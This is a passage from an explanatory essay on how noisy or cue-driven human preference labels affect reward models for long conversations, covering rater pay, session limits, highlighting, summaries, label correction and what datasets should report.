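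Additional label noise also does more damage when the noise rate is already high. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model's outputs won. When the noise rate was below 30%, ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. If the labels for long conversations are already noisy, a small increase in noise could therefore do more harm there than in short conversations.

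Which comparisons are mislabeled may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. *Impact of Preference Noise* found no significant difference between three kinds of noise at the same rate. Wu found that swapping the labels of the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters who guess on close comparisons would still get about half of them right.

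None of these simulations concentrated the errors in long transcripts. Wu's reward models also accepted at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so they could not have used most of a long transcript even with perfect labels.

### Mistakes that follow a cue

When raters share a shortcut, the reward model learns to reward it. In the earlier example, where raters choose by bold text on 40% of comparisons, the better reply wins 85% of the time when it has more bold text and 45% when it has less. A reward model that matches these win rates scores the better reply 1.73 above the worse one in the first case and 0.20 below it in the second.

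A reward model that adds up points for quality and bold text must give 0.77 points for being the better reply and 0.97 for having more bold text to fit both gaps. The language model would then increase its reward more by adding bold text than by improving its answer. If the raters who follow bold text flipped coins instead, the reward model would give 0.62 points for quality and none for bold text. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the raters who follow bold text would only make the 0.97 estimate more precise.

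The two kinds of error are harder to separate in real training. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels at random, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The original labels probably favoured longer replies slightly, and length is an easy pattern for a model to learn when the evidence about quality is noisy. Random errors on long transcripts might therefore strengthen a reward model's preference for surface cues even if the raters ignore those cues.

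### More judgments per comparison

In the same example, where each rater is right 65% of the time, a majority of three is right 72% of the time if coin flips cause the errors and 68% if bold text does. For very large panels, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% with coin flips but falls towards 50% with bold text.

Three raters who each read 2,800 words need about 35 minutes between them. Extra votes are worth buying if the mistakes are mostly random, and a developer can estimate how random they are by asking people to judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their mistakes were independent and each judgment matched the person's settled preference with probability *a*, then

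$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.68$$

which gives *a* = 0.8, or a flip rate of 20%. This is a rough estimate from very few people, and some may have changed their minds. Like any repeated comparison, it also misses shared shortcuts.

Because weak preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on comparisons that participants had marked "much better". Raters who are unsure because they skimmed a long transcript may choose "slightly better" more often, so this filter could remove many long conversations along with the noise.

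Asking raters to explain their choices may also make them more careful, but a fluent explanation gives a developer little evidence that they were. Wang and colleagues required 10 to 50 words of justification for each judgment in HelpSteer3-Preference. In Wu's experiment with 50 crowdworkers, the page that asked for reasons secretly displayed the rejected reply on four of 20 comparisons. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and the explanations they gave after missing one were no different in length or timing from those they gave for their actual choices. The replies had at most 500 characters, so the participants hadn't lost track of a long text. They may still have chosen carefully before the swap.

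### Pay and session length

Under a fixed fee, raters earn less per hour if they take longer to read. Paying them for the time careful reading takes removes that penalty without hiding anything from them. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. But Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. The two platforms also attract different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

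In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour for all the time they took to check long summaries, which was sometimes half an hour to an hour more than planned. At those rates, one judgment of 2,800 words costs about $3 to $4, and three cost $9 to $12. Time limits should also increase with length, with a margin for slower readers. A randomised comparison of pay schemes on long transcripts would show whether the extra pay leads people to read more of the text.

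The evidence for shortening sessions is weaker. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators judged 60 pairs of stories, each story roughly 500 words long, on six qualities. Their pace stayed steady, with no sign of rushing towards the end. But their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and an average reader can read only about 430 of the 1,000 words in 108 seconds. An annotator who skims every pair also keeps a steady pace, and a shorter session wouldn't stop the skimming.

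If a developer limits sessions, a word limit makes more sense than an item limit. A limit of 10,000 words would allow ten comparisons of average length or three long ones, with at most about 40 minutes of reading. But the developer would have to recruit and train more people, and would have fewer judgments from each person to check their reliability.

### Giving raters less to judge or read

Krishna and colleagues tested whether raters could judge only part of a long text. The summaries they used averaged just over 200 words, but the sources were much longer: science-fiction stories averaging about 5,200 words and biomedical articles averaging about 3,100. Raters either scored a whole summary for accuracy or marked each clause as supported or unsupported by the source, and the researchers averaged those marks.

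Raters agreed more when they marked individual clauses than when they scored whole summaries. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 on average across the tests. Part of this gain presumably comes from averaging many small judgments. For the stories, the two sets of scores also came from different people. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

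The researchers then used a random half of each rater's clause marks. The resulting scores had a Kendall's *τ* of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, so both sets ranked roughly 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries in the same order. The standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

Sampling works less well when one rare detail matters, as Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. If a summary has a single error, a rater who marks a random half of the clauses will miss it half the time, but three raters who mark different random halves will all miss it only 12.5% of the time. Giving each rater a different sample also produced more accurate scores in the researchers' early tests.

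For preference judgments, the saving would be smaller than it seems. Raters in LongEval judged fewer clauses but could still consult the whole source, and almost all who answered a questionnaire thought they needed to read all of it. A developer could instead show each rater only half of the turns in a history, but that would hide the message about the father's trouble with stairs from half of the raters. Sampling parts of the replies is safer, as long as every rater sees the full history and the same parts of both replies.

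Highlighting relevant passages leaves the whole text in view. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 100 summaries, half of which contained a planted error. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. The median time per clause was 41 seconds without highlights, 48 with automatic ones and 40 with handmade ones. On the first five clauses, however, automatic highlights cut the time from 116 seconds to 85, and handmade ones to 60. Raters needed less help once they knew the source. Highlights might therefore save more time for raters who make a single choice about each transcript, because they never get to know it that well. But highlights could also discourage raters from reading the rest, and the best automatic method placed the right sentence among its top three suggestions only 61% of the time.

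#### Summaries of the history

A summary saves more reading but removes more evidence. *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of recording what users want. Four annotators each labelled 288 full dialogues, and also labelled items in IterChat, a format that lists the user's earlier preferences followed by the latest exchange. With IterChat, the average time fell from 4.08 hours to 2.92, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 73% to 84%.

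These annotators were extracting facts such as a price limit, which are easier to summarise than everything that might affect a choice between two replies. They spent only about 51 seconds on each full dialogue, so the texts must have been short. In the project's food dataset, GPT-4 wrote the full dialogues from the preference lists, and people then corrected them. Because the dialogues were written from the lists, the lists leave out very little, whereas a summary of a real conversation might leave out the father. The GPT-4 summaries that Siro and colleagues tested were much less reliable than these lists.

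When a summary omits something, all the raters who rely on it miss the same information, so adding raters wouldn't correct the error. A developer could limit this risk by keeping the full transcript one click away and having separate raters judge a random tenth of the comparisons using the full transcript. If those raters often prefer a different reply, the summaries are leaving out something important.

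### Correcting the labels afterwards

Statistical correction needs no extra reading and hides nothing from raters. If a developer knows the random flip rate, the earlier formula can run in reverse:

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Correcting an observed win rate of 74% with a flip rate *e* of 20% recovers the true rate of 90%. But if the developer applies an overall flip rate of 10% to long conversations whose actual rate is 20%, the corrected figure is only 80%. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of *e* for each range of lengths.

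This correction fails when the errors depend on a cue. Suppose raters choose by bold text on 40% of comparisons and the developer treats this as a 20% flip rate. When the better reply has more bold text, the correction raises its win rate from 85% to an impossible 108%. If the better reply has less bold text, its win rate drops from 45% to 42%, further from the true rate.

A cue needs its own term in the model, like the style terms in LMSYS's chatbot rankings. *TokenRatio* (2026) includes the difference in length between two outputs, so that researchers can estimate how often one system would win if the lengths were equal. In the running example, removing the effect of bold text in the same way leaves the 0.77 points for quality, or a win rate of 68%. Careful raters would have reached 75%, and the gap remains because the correction removes only the reward for bold text and can't make up for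 the raters' inattention.

Correcting for length can also remove part of the effect of quality, if longer replies are sometimes longer because they answer more of the user's questions. Using a single weight also treats length as equally important after two turns and after twenty.

Other training methods are designed to tolerate bad labels without modelling the errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested one such method with labels flipped at random and with labels flipped to favour shorter replies. In both cases, the method predicted preferences better than the competing methods. The simulated bias depended on the length of the reply, though, so the test provides little evidence about errors that build up with the length of the history.

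### What datasets should report

All these remedies depend on knowing where the errors are, and overall averages can hide them. Suppose raters agree on 65% of 9,000 short comparisons and 52% of 1,000 long ones. Overall agreement is then 63.7%, almost the same as for short comparisons alone.

A dataset should therefore give these figures for each range of lengths, measured in words and separately for the history and the replies:

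- the number of comparisons and the number of raters for each
- the median judging time
- agreement before and after exclusions
- the number of judgments that each exclusion rule removed

It should also state any length limit used to choose the conversations. Readers can learn little from a range with 100 comparisons, since the margin of error on its agreement rate is about ten percentage points either way.

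Some of this information is available for recent datasets. HelpSteer3-Preference reports its length limit and average lengths, but it reports agreement by subject rather than by length, and only after filtering. Filtering can change measured agreement a lot. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for about 12,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the 9,125 in HelpSteer2-Preference, which appears to be the same collection after filtering.

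*InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations with text and images, reports that 41.92% of its 52,600 conversations have at least five turns, but this measures length in turns rather than words. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people, so outside researchers could calculate agreement at different lengths.

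Researchers can count the long conversations among the 140,000 that LMArena released in July 2025, but they can't measure how often voters agree about them because the data lack repeated judgments. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* explains, voters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves, and the same prompt almost never appears with another pair of models.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people judging 100 items from each of two datasets, at an average of 56 to 57 seconds per item, and found that logging their activity added no cost. It removed pauses of more than 30 seconds to exclude breaks. An average reader gets through about 120 words in 30 seconds, so anyone reading a long paragraph without touching the mouse could seem idle. With long transcripts, this rule could delete the most careful reading, so datasets should include times both with and without the pauses.
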